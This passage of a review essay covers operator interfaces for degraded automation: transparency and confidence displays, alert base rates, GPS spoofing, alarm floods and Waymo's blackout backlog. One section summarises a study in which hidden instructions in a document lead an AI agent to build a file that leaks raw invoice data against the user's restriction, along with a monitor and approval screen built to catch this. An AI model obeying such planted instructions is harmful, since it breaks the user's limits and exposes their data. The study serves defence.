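Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this kind of task. High transparency made people faster and lowered their reported workload. They accepted more of the good advice and became better overall at telling good advice from bad. However, they also became more inclined to agree, and they did not reliably refuse more of the bad advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that people who were shown more information checked the automation less. A full display can lead people to assume that someone has already checked the advice.

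Some arithmetic shows why this matters for degraded systems. If a share $r$ of the advice is right, and the operator accepts a share $h$ of the good advice and refuses a share $c$ of the bad, then

$$\text{accuracy} = rh + (1-r)c$$

In the first of the 2025 experiments, high transparency raised $h$ from 0.88 to 0.92. At $r = 0.8$, that adds about three percentage points to accuracy if $c$ stays the same. The experiment found no reliable change in $c$, although $c$ was lowest with high transparency. If $c$ did fall by four points, the display would still raise accuracy by 2.4 points at $r = 0.8$. At $r = 0.5$ the gain would be zero, and at lower values of $r$ the display would reduce accuracy.

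That calculation assumes people respond to the display in the same way when the system gets worse, and they may not. Short's (2026) master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports a trend towards transparency helping most when automation is less reliable. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average with a high-transparency display and 18.0 seconds with a medium one. This benefit did not differ reliably between good and poor automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which also varied the confidence information, found gains on every measure. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency has not protected people's accuracy under high time pressure.

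### Letting operators choose how much to see

If too much information is a burden, designers could let operators ask for more when they want it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation to the US Army in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They gave 24 Army aviators a computer test with four simultaneous tasks, while software estimated each aviator's workload and either offered to take over tasks or took them over without asking. In half the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and reasons.

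The transparent display raised the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. They were also worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would come next, the opposite of what one would expect from the SAT model. The best combination was a display that left out the reasons and a system that let the aviator decide when to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues advise hiding the details by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of flight. These results come from a test battery, not real flying. The aviators had four tasks competing for their attention, whereas Tatasciore's participants had only one decision to make, which might explain why the extra information burdened the aviators more.

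Tatasciore and colleagues tested on-demand transparency in two experiments, with 73 students in the first and 88 in the second. In one part of each experiment, the students could choose low or high transparency for each mission. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. About 16% of students in the first experiment and 24% in the second never chose it.

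In the first experiment, the students tended to ask for more information on missions they found harder. They rated these missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they were no more likely to ask for it on high-risk missions, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy compared with either fixed display.

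This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the fixed high-transparency display did not clearly beat the low one in these two experiments either. The first experiment mixed high- and low-transparency trials, which may have stopped students from learning to use the extra information. The participants were also novices who were still improving when they finished. On-demand information has a more basic problem with degraded systems, because it works only if something prompts the operator to ask for it. An operator will ask for details if the mission looks hard, but a system can be badly degraded while the mission looks easy.

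### An approval study with AI agents

AI agents that ask before they act are a newer test of the argument for transparency. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one of the documents cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

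This agent can no longer rely on what it reads, so it is degraded even though no part of it has failed, much like a car that sees a school bus from a bad angle. A person who sees only the final request is unlikely to notice. A complete log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence, but the reader would have to find the relevant steps and connect them.

Hossain and colleagues therefore designed an approval screen they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, based on four principles.

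1. Restate what the user asked for. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. Tie the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review. Shajari's check for out-of-date permissions serves a similar purpose.
3. State the combined consequence. Just above the buttons, the invoice screen reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that sending it would pass it to the auditor.
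4. Make every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

The third principle comes closest to Level 3 of the SAT model, since it involves projecting an outcome. The reviewer has to compare the consequence with the restriction, because the screen does not label the action a violation.

The information comes from a separate monitor and never from the agent's own account. The monitor records each action and keeps track of where every file came from. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits the history $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

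$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

This is deliberately cautious, because a file inherits an input's history even if the agent copied nothing from it. The monitor then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960. The first interface was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also showed the original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them by the four principles.

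| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. Organising the same facts reduced them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjusting for task type, workflow length and similar differences. The 95% interval for that adjusted difference runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organisation alone may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, because the interval for the 5.4-second difference just excludes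 zero.

Volunteers rated their workload higher with both detailed interfaces, at about 44 out of 100 with the log and 43 with the ledger, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. They also refused more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe, replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would, at the study's rates, prevent about 31 unsafe approvals and cause about 580 more refusals of legitimate requests. This is only a rough estimate, because people would probably behave differently if unsafe requests were that rare, but an even split between legitimate and unsafe requests makes the trade-off look better than it would be in most workplaces.

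Hossain and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so professional reviewers might do better or worse. The researchers did not preregister their analysis (commit to it publicly before seeing the data), and they describe it as exploratory. People using the ledger still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

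A reviewer using the ledger also has to trust the monitor's summary. All the summaries in the user study were correct, so the study does not show whether people would catch a wrong one. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions by itself, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and another's fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. Both ran on small models far weaker than those now in use.

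Those figures assume a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor found 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Blocking every unknown case then meant the agent could finish only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a system could send such cases to a person and state exactly what evidence is missing, but they have not tested whether people would decide those cases well.

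## The case for showing how far sensors and advice can be trusted

Seeing a system's reasons helps an operator check its advice, but checking takes time, and an operator with other work to do cannot check everything. Some researchers would therefore show operators which cases need checking. A confidence display does this by indicating how likely the system is to be right in each case, so the operator can accept the safe cases and check the doubtful ones. An overall reliability figure doesn't distinguish between cases. An operator who learns that an aid is right 90% of the time can expect ten mistakes in every hundred cases but doesn't know which ten, so they can only accept everything, including the mistakes, or check everything and save no effort.

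Overall figures are especially misleading for a degraded system. For example, the inspection drone that has lost satellite positioning and is steering by camera might locate itself correctly 95% of the time on average, but only half the time over unbroken forest and almost always over roads and rivers. An operator deciding whether to let it cross a forest needs the figure for forest. The manufacturer may also have measured the average in good conditions, before anything went wrong.

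### What an alert means when faults are rare

Suppose a monitor watches a sensor and raises an alert when the sensor seems faulty. Let $r$ be the base rate, the share of checks on which the sensor really is faulty. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the share of real faults that set off the alert, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of checks on a healthy sensor that set it off anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the sensor is faulty, given an alert:

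$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}$$

When faults have a base rate of 1%, and the alert has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that an alert signals a real fault is about 16%. In 10,000 checks there are 100 real faults, and 95 of them set off the alert. In the other 9,900 checks the sensor is healthy, but the alert still goes off in 5% of them, or 495. That makes 590 alerts, of which 95 signal a real fault.

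Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through the same figures for an airport officer whose luggage scanner is "correct 95 percent of the time". They give several reasons why people misjudge the chance that an alarm means a threat. The officer may not know how rare threats are, or may know but not take it into account. The officer can also easily confuse that chance with the chance that a threat sets off the alarm, which is 95%.

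Now suppose conditions get worse and the sensor is faulty on 20% of checks. The monitor is as good as before, but an alert now has an 83% chance of being real. An operator who responds to alerts the same way in both settings will be wrong in one of them, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

The costs can be put into the calculation. If an unnecessary response costs $c$ and ignoring a real fault costs $L$, responding is worthwhile when the chance $p$ that the fault is real satisfies

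$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If there is a 16% chance that a fault is real, an operator should respond only if ignoring a real fault would do more than about five times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Switching to a spare sensor easily meets that condition, but abandoning the mission might not. At 83%, responding is worthwhile even if ignoring a real fault would do only a quarter as much harm as responding to a false alarm.

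If the officer has only the alarm to go on, every bag that sets it off has the same 16% chance, so the officer should open all of them or none, depending on the consequences of opening a bag and of leaving it closed. Du and colleagues conclude from the 16% figure that the officer needs to open only 16 bags for every 100 alarms, but this does not follow, because the officer does not know which 16. Choosing between bags requires information about each one, which is probably the best argument for giving each message its own confidence.

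### Which number to display

The same detector can be described with several percentages. Du and colleagues compared three kinds of percentage in an experiment with 60 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for a person in photographs from simulated drones. A detector called out "Danger" when it registered a person and otherwise stayed silent. The students could see only one task at a time, so each look at the photographs took time away from the joystick task.

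One group saw how often the detector was right overall. A second group saw its predictive values, meaning how often its alerts were right and how often its silence was. The third saw its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate, the share of empty scenes on which it stayed silent. Every student worked with both a less reliable and a more reliable detector. The table shows how often students accepted the detector's silence without looking at the photographs.

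| Figures shown | Less reliable detector | Silence accepted | More reliable detector | Silence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Predictive values (alert, silence) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 78%, 97% | 91% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87%, 69% | 38% | 93%, 89% | 60% |

When the less reliable detector gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time for all three groups, but only the second group saw that number, and its members checked far less. Students in the other groups made many checks that found nothing. All three groups were about equally accurate at spotting people, but the students who had seen hit rates did worst on the joystick task and had the lowest combined scores. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they followed an alert without checking. Some students said the joystick task was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs.

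Hit rates should therefore stay off an operator's display. Operators need to know how likely a sensor's report is to be correct. Predictive values provide this, but they change with the base rate. The experiment could not reveal this drawback because a person was present in a fixed 30% of trials. A manufacturer can measure $h$ and $f$ on a test bench, but the base rate depends on where and when the system is working. A figure calculated for clear weather will be wrong in fog, when the operator needs it most. A designer who displays a predictive value has to keep the base rate up to date or state the conditions for which the figure holds.

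A count such as "Of the last 100 alerts like this, 16 were real" may also work better than a percentage such as "16% probability of fault". Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts than with percentages, although they did not test this themselves.

### Ice on the aircraft

The best-known evidence for confidence displays comes from a study of pilots dealing with ice, which can make an aircraft stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

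Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls from icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work. The last result may be the most useful for degraded systems, because a pilot who knows that the advice is doubtful can treat the first action as a trial and watch for signs that it was wrong.

Sarter also led an earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, which compared status displays, which show the pilot what the problem is, with command displays, which show what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with no aid, flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the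 effect was largest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. The paper recommends status displays in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

Like a command display, an authorisation request presents the operator with a specific action. A pilot who sees only "Descend to 8,000 feet?" has little to check, but if the request also says "Ice detected on the tail, low confidence", the pilot can compare that reading with how the aircraft feels. The experiment did not test such requests and had only nine pilots per group, but its results suggest that a request should include the reading it is based on.

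### Friend, or no reply

Canadian researchers studied a similar problem with a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the work for Canada's defence research agency. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown". The target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

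When a device shows "unknown", the probability that the person is an enemy depends on how common enemies are, but the device shows the same word regardless. Suppose there are no civilians, one friendly transponder in ten has failed, and no enemy carries a friendly transponder. By Bayes' rule, if half the people a soldier meets are enemies, an "unknown" is an enemy 91% of the time. If one in ten is an enemy, the figure drops to 53%, and a soldier who shoots at every "unknown" will be shooting at a friend almost half the time.

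In the first of three experiments on trust in the device, participants had difficulty estimating its reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust in the device and their use of it became more appropriate. The researchers judged appropriate use by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker, whose willingness to shoot they calculated from the share of enemies and how serious each mistake would be. According to Du and colleagues, the figure participants were told was the predictive value of an "unknown", which fits Du and colleagues' own results.

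The third experiment tested ways of displaying the device's reliability. People relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. They also became better at telling friend from enemy when the display used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. A soldier looking at a target can probably take in a fading symbol more easily than a percentage in the corner.

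The three experiments used simulated tasks, and Bryant does not describe the participants as soldiers. The reliability figure also covered all "unknown" replies together, so knowing it did not help participants distinguish one "unknown" from another. The experiments therefore give more direct support for disclosing overall reliability accurately than for showing a confidence level for each reply.

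### When people follow the number

One objection to confidence displays is that people may use the number instead of looking. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. An aid displayed a confidence level of 25%, 50% or 75%, which matched how often a target was present. The students followed these figures closely. With clear images, they reported a target in about 8 of 24 trials at 25% confidence, 13 at 50% and 18 at 75%.

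False alarms also seemed to rise with the aid's confidence. When the images were poor, the students reported a target in 41% of the empty scenes if the aid gave a confidence of 25%, and in 81% if it gave 75%. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own thinking.

The figures can be read more favourably, because the students did not make more false alarms in total when the aid was confident. At 75% confidence, only 6 of the 24 scenes were empty, so an 81% rate means about five false alarms. At 25% confidence, 18 scenes were empty, so a 41% rate means about seven. Someone who knows that a target is probably there should report one on weaker evidence, which necessarily raises the false-alarm rate in the few empty scenes.

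The students' response to descriptions of the aid is harder to defend. Some read that it was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its confidence figures were equally accurate in both cases. When the images were poor and the aid reported 50% confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported targets in 68% of empty scenes, compared with 58% for the others. The descriptions contained no true information about the aid, but they changed how students interpreted the figure. A brand name or a confident tone might have the same effect on an operator who can't see well enough to judge independently.

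### The experiment that found no benefit

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, is the most direct test of confidence against transparency. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds to decide and advice that was right 75% of the time. Every student used both a low- and a high-transparency display. For 67 of them, each recommendation was also labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The instructions explained that these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

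As in the group's other experiments, transparency led students to accept more of the good advice (from about 86% to 91% in this study) but not to refuse more of the bad advice. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. On average, students with labels chose correctly on about 85% of missions, compared with about 84% for those without.

The students paid attention to the labels. When the aid was somewhat confident rather than highly confident, they took longer (12.0 seconds compared with 10.3), accepted less of its good advice (87% compared with 91%) and refused more of its bad advice (74% compared with 64%). The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to study the reasons on the high-transparency display and so catch more mistakes, but they found no such combined effect.

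### Why the results conflict

The most convincing explanation for the difference from the icing study is the researchers' own, that low-confidence advice was less accurate in the icing study. McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low, compared with 90% and 60% for the students' aid.

Showing confidence can improve a decision only if it changes what the operator does. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and the operator has no other evidence, advice is worth following whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The icing aid's low-confidence advice was right much less often than that, so a pilot could gain by doing the opposite. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, some pilots reported this strategy, and it failed them when low-confidence advice was correct. For the students, advice with either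 label was more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who relied on the labels alone would have accepted all the advice and been right 75% of the time, the same as without the labels.

The students could also check the advice, so the labels might have helped by showing them when to check, but there was little accuracy to gain. During practice, they had chosen correctly on 82% to 84% of missions without any aid. With highly confident advice they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all of it. Accepting all of it would have raised their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, assuming they handled the other missions as they did.

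Another explanation is that seeing an aid's confidence mostly saves the operator effort, which helps only if the operator has something else to do. The researchers note that studies in which graded alarms helped had given people a second task, and suggest that this might explain the difference. Du and colleagues' results fit this well, because their students improved on the joystick task but not on detection. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were also flying an aircraft while they used the aid, whereas the students choosing vehicles had only one task. In two other single-task studies that the researchers cite, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and none of the formats tested for showing the aid's confidence improved how they used the aid.

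The researchers also point out that the two labels appeared equally often, so extra caution with one and extra acceptance with the other roughly cancelled out. That explains why the students were no more or less inclined to agree overall, but not why they did not become more accurate, since each label shifted their decisions in the right direction.

Experience could also matter, because one study tested instructor pilots and the other undergraduates. No single experiment seems to have varied the reliability of low-confidence advice, the number of tasks and the operators' experience, so the first explanation is the best supported mainly because it follows from the arithmetic. If it is right, designers should show confidence when it can fall low enough to change the decision, but a value that only moves between 90% and 95% will rarely be worth the display space.

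However, students in the experiment caught fewer of the aid's mistakes when its stated confidence was high, and seeing its reasons did not prevent this. The researchers expect problems when an aid has missed something and its stated confidence is wrong as a result.

### When the confidence itself is false

Satellite navigation has this problem now. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of very weak radio signals sent by satellites. Jamming obscures these signals with noise so that the receiver cannot calculate its position, while spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make it calculate the wrong one. Airliners encounter both near several conflict zones.

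Jamming is easier for a crew to recognise than spoofing, because the receiver can detect that it has no usable signal and the aircraft can display a message. A spoofed receiver may give no warning. Receivers commonly compare satellite signals with one another and reject any that disagree with the rest, but counterfeit signals that all agree can pass this check. A confidence display that relied on this check alone would then show high confidence even if the position was many miles out.

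The false position can then spread through the aircraft. The flight management computer may accept it, and the autopilot may turn to correct an error that does not exist. Inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's movements without outside signals, ought to be the backup, but on some aircraft it takes corrections from the satellite receiver and can pick up the error. The transponder may broadcast the wrong position to controllers and nearby aircraft. The terrain warning system compares the position with a stored map of the ground, so it can give a false warning to pull up or fail to warn the crew about a real mountain. Counterfeit signals can also carry the wrong time and disrupt the aircraft's clocks. Some of this equipment does not recover when the aircraft leaves the area.

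As on the 737 MAX, crews therefore tend to see the consequences before they know the cause. The map shifts, the clock jumps, or a terrain warning sounds at cruising altitude, often with no message identifying spoofing as the cause. Crews can still find the problem by comparing sources. They may notice a ground speed inconsistent with the airspeed and wind, or a growing gap between the satellite and inertial positions.

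The right response to a terrain warning depends on where the aircraft is. Spoofing raises the false-alarm rate $f$, so a warning in an affected area is less likely to be real. At 35,000 feet, higher than any mountain, the base rate $r$ is zero and the crew can safely disregard the warning. On an approach among mountains, the warning may still be false, but ignoring a real one could destroy the aircraft, so even a small chance that it is real justifies climbing. A message that marked the terrain warning as "unreliable" throughout the flight would be accurate, but it could encourage the crew to ignore the warning on the approach.

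In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, published a joint plan for dealing with interference. It recommends standard radio calls for reporting interference and standard codes in the notices that pilots read before a flight. In the formula's terms, better reports give crews a base rate for spoofing on their route. The plan also recommends technical work to reduce false terrain warnings, receivers that recover faster and more reliably, portable spoofing detectors, and a minimum network of traditional ground-based navigation aids.

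Ground aids matter most for deciding how far to trust the sensors, because a radio beacon gives the crew a position that does not depend on satellite signals. A spoofed satellite receiver cannot check itself this way, however sophisticated its confidence display, and an AI model that reports its own confidence may have the same limitation.

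## The case for fewer requests and a safe default

Reasons and confidence levels are useful only to an operator who has time to read them. Some designers treat the operator's attention as the scarcest resource in the system. They would rank messages by urgency, hold back those that can wait, and have the system ask a question only when a person can add something it lacks. They would also design the system so that a late answer, for example from an operator busy with forty other vehicles, slows the service but doesn't put anyone in danger.

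### Alarm floods

Process engineers came to this view after computers made alarms much easier to add. On an old control panel, each alarm needed its own wiring and lamp, but in a computerised control room an engineer can add one by changing a setting.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control system showed a vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut, and the plant kept pumping hydrocarbons into the vessel. About five hours later, liquid overfilled a drum in the flare system and broke a corroded pipe. Some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that the excessive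 number of alarms made their response less effective. It also criticises the control-room graphics, which gave no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running.

Many of the 275 alarms were probably true. When a vessel cannot drain, its level rises, then its pressure rises, and then nearby equipment drifts out of range. Each change can set off several alarms. Like the 737 MAX crews, the operators had to find one fault among its many consequences.

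Two sets of guidance now give limits for how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, from an association of British plant operators, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. In the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than 10 alarms as manageable and 20 to 100 as hard to cope with. Above 100, it says operators are likely to stop using the alarm system. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, says a flood begins when one operator gets more than 10 alarms in ten minutes, and recommends that plants spend less than 1% of their time in one. If the Milford Haven operators shared the alarms equally, each got about 125 in ten minutes. These limits are based on engineering judgement, and five alarms could be too many if each needs a complicated response.

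To meet them, engineers ask what the operator should do about each alarm. If there is nothing to do, they remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry. In its summary of the accident, IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends documenting the response to every alarm and limiting the total to what an operator can effectively monitor. Engineers can also write logic that silences a low-flow alarm when someone has deliberately stopped the pump, or that groups the consequences of a fault under its cause.

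But such logic depends on correct readings. At Milford Haven, a rule that began "if the outlet valve is open" would have relied on a false reading of the valve's position.

### What flight decks hold back

Airliners rank their alerts by how soon the crew must act. Under US certification rules, a warning needs an immediate response, a caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory needs awareness and may need a later response.

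On Airbus aircraft such as the A320, the alerting system suppresses many messages from 80 knots on the take-off roll until the aircraft reaches about 1,500 feet. It still warns of an engine fire but delays messages about minor faults. Abandoning a take-off becomes more dangerous as speed increases, so a message about a minor fault could do more harm than the fault. The system displays a short memo while it is holding messages back, so the crew does not take a lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

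Ranking the queue does not make it shorter. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart shortly after the plane left Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures the alerting system displayed. They landed safely, but they had that much time only because the aircraft could still fly.

### The San Francisco blackout

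On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

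Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were dark from noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

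Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. In its report on a March 2026 hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. Only 829 cars were in the area, so that figure seems to be a count of stops. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve a car in 63 cases, which matches the remaining 4% of stops.

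Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, whereas Waymo said in its filing that the volume of requests was to blame. Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble.

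### Why the questions arrived together

On an ordinary day, cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a confusing set of cones. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of asking in any minute, for an average of 8 requests a minute. Because the reasons are unrelated, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week. Ten agents who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 20 requests a minute, so they seem to have plenty of capacity.

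A blackout gives every car the same reason at the same time. Suppose the chance of asking rises to 5% a minute, so that 40 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car that is already waiting does not ask again. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $p$ the chance that a moving car asks in a given minute, and $\mu$ the number of requests the agents can answer per minute. The number of waiting cars $W$ levels off when requests arrive as fast as agents answer them:

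$$p(N - W) = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = N - \frac{\mu}{p}$$

With these numbers, $W = 800 - 20/0.05 = 400$. Half the fleet is stopped, and a new request waits 20 minutes for an answer, although no car is faulty and no agent has slowed down. About 160 cars are already waiting after the first ten minutes, so the company has little time to react.

Doubling the number of agents or halving the number of questions would clear this backlog. Adding agents is expensive, because a worse event that raised $p$ to 10% would need 40 of them, while an ordinary day keeps only four busy on average. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, nevertheless says the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for a catastrophic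 failure.

The published figures suggest that San Francisco's average load was not very high. If Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in the six hours before the suspension, they crossed about 20 a minute. Waymo's 70 or so agents on duty could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a three-minute answer. Staffing in December may have been different, and the agents were also serving other cities. Still, the backlog probably came from a sharp peak or from how the company handled the queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has seen poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning such requests, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first.

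Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. One person's confirmation of the outage replaces hundreds of separate ones, and each car still determines when it is its turn to go. But if the company marks a region by mistake, any car there might treat a working signal that it cannot see properly as dead.

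According to SFCTA, Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, but would not say when it would have more capacity to respond. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were again involved in gridlock in the city on the Fourth of July 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Holiday crowds can jam a street even when the traffic signals are working, so the July gridlock does not mean the December fix failed.

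### What a car does if nobody answers

UN Regulation 157 contains a carefully specified safe default. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the driver may look away from the road. The driver must stay in the seat, belted and able to take over. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

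When the system can't continue, it issues a request for the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If the reason is unexpected, it issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The signal must escalate within four seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.

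If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request started, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over. The distance it needs at speed $v$, with a waiting time $t$ and deceleration $a$, is

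$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 130 km/h, a vehicle that waits ten seconds before braking travels 361 metres at normal speed and another 163 metres while braking, just over half a kilometre in total. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

The system also checks that the driver is available to respond. If the driver seems unavailable, for instance because their eyes are closed, the car gives a warning, and if this continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. The system can therefore detect an unresponsive driver before it meets a problem on the road.

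Ten seconds may be too short for a driver absorbed in a film to take over, which is a question for research on take-over times. The regulation does not depend entirely on that limit being long enough, because a driver who responds after twelve seconds finds the car slowing down in its lane with its hazard lights on. Most designs for remote assistance have a similar rule for lost connections. On the evening of the blackout, most cars seem to have stayed connected but received late responses, and their default in that situation was to wait where they were.

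### When stopping is dangerous

A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to inattentive drivers behind it. The regulation's phrase is accurate in this respect, because the manoeuvre minimises risk without removing it.

Smith argues that the concept of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, has arguably not reached that condition. For four years he has been pressing for such a limit in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation.

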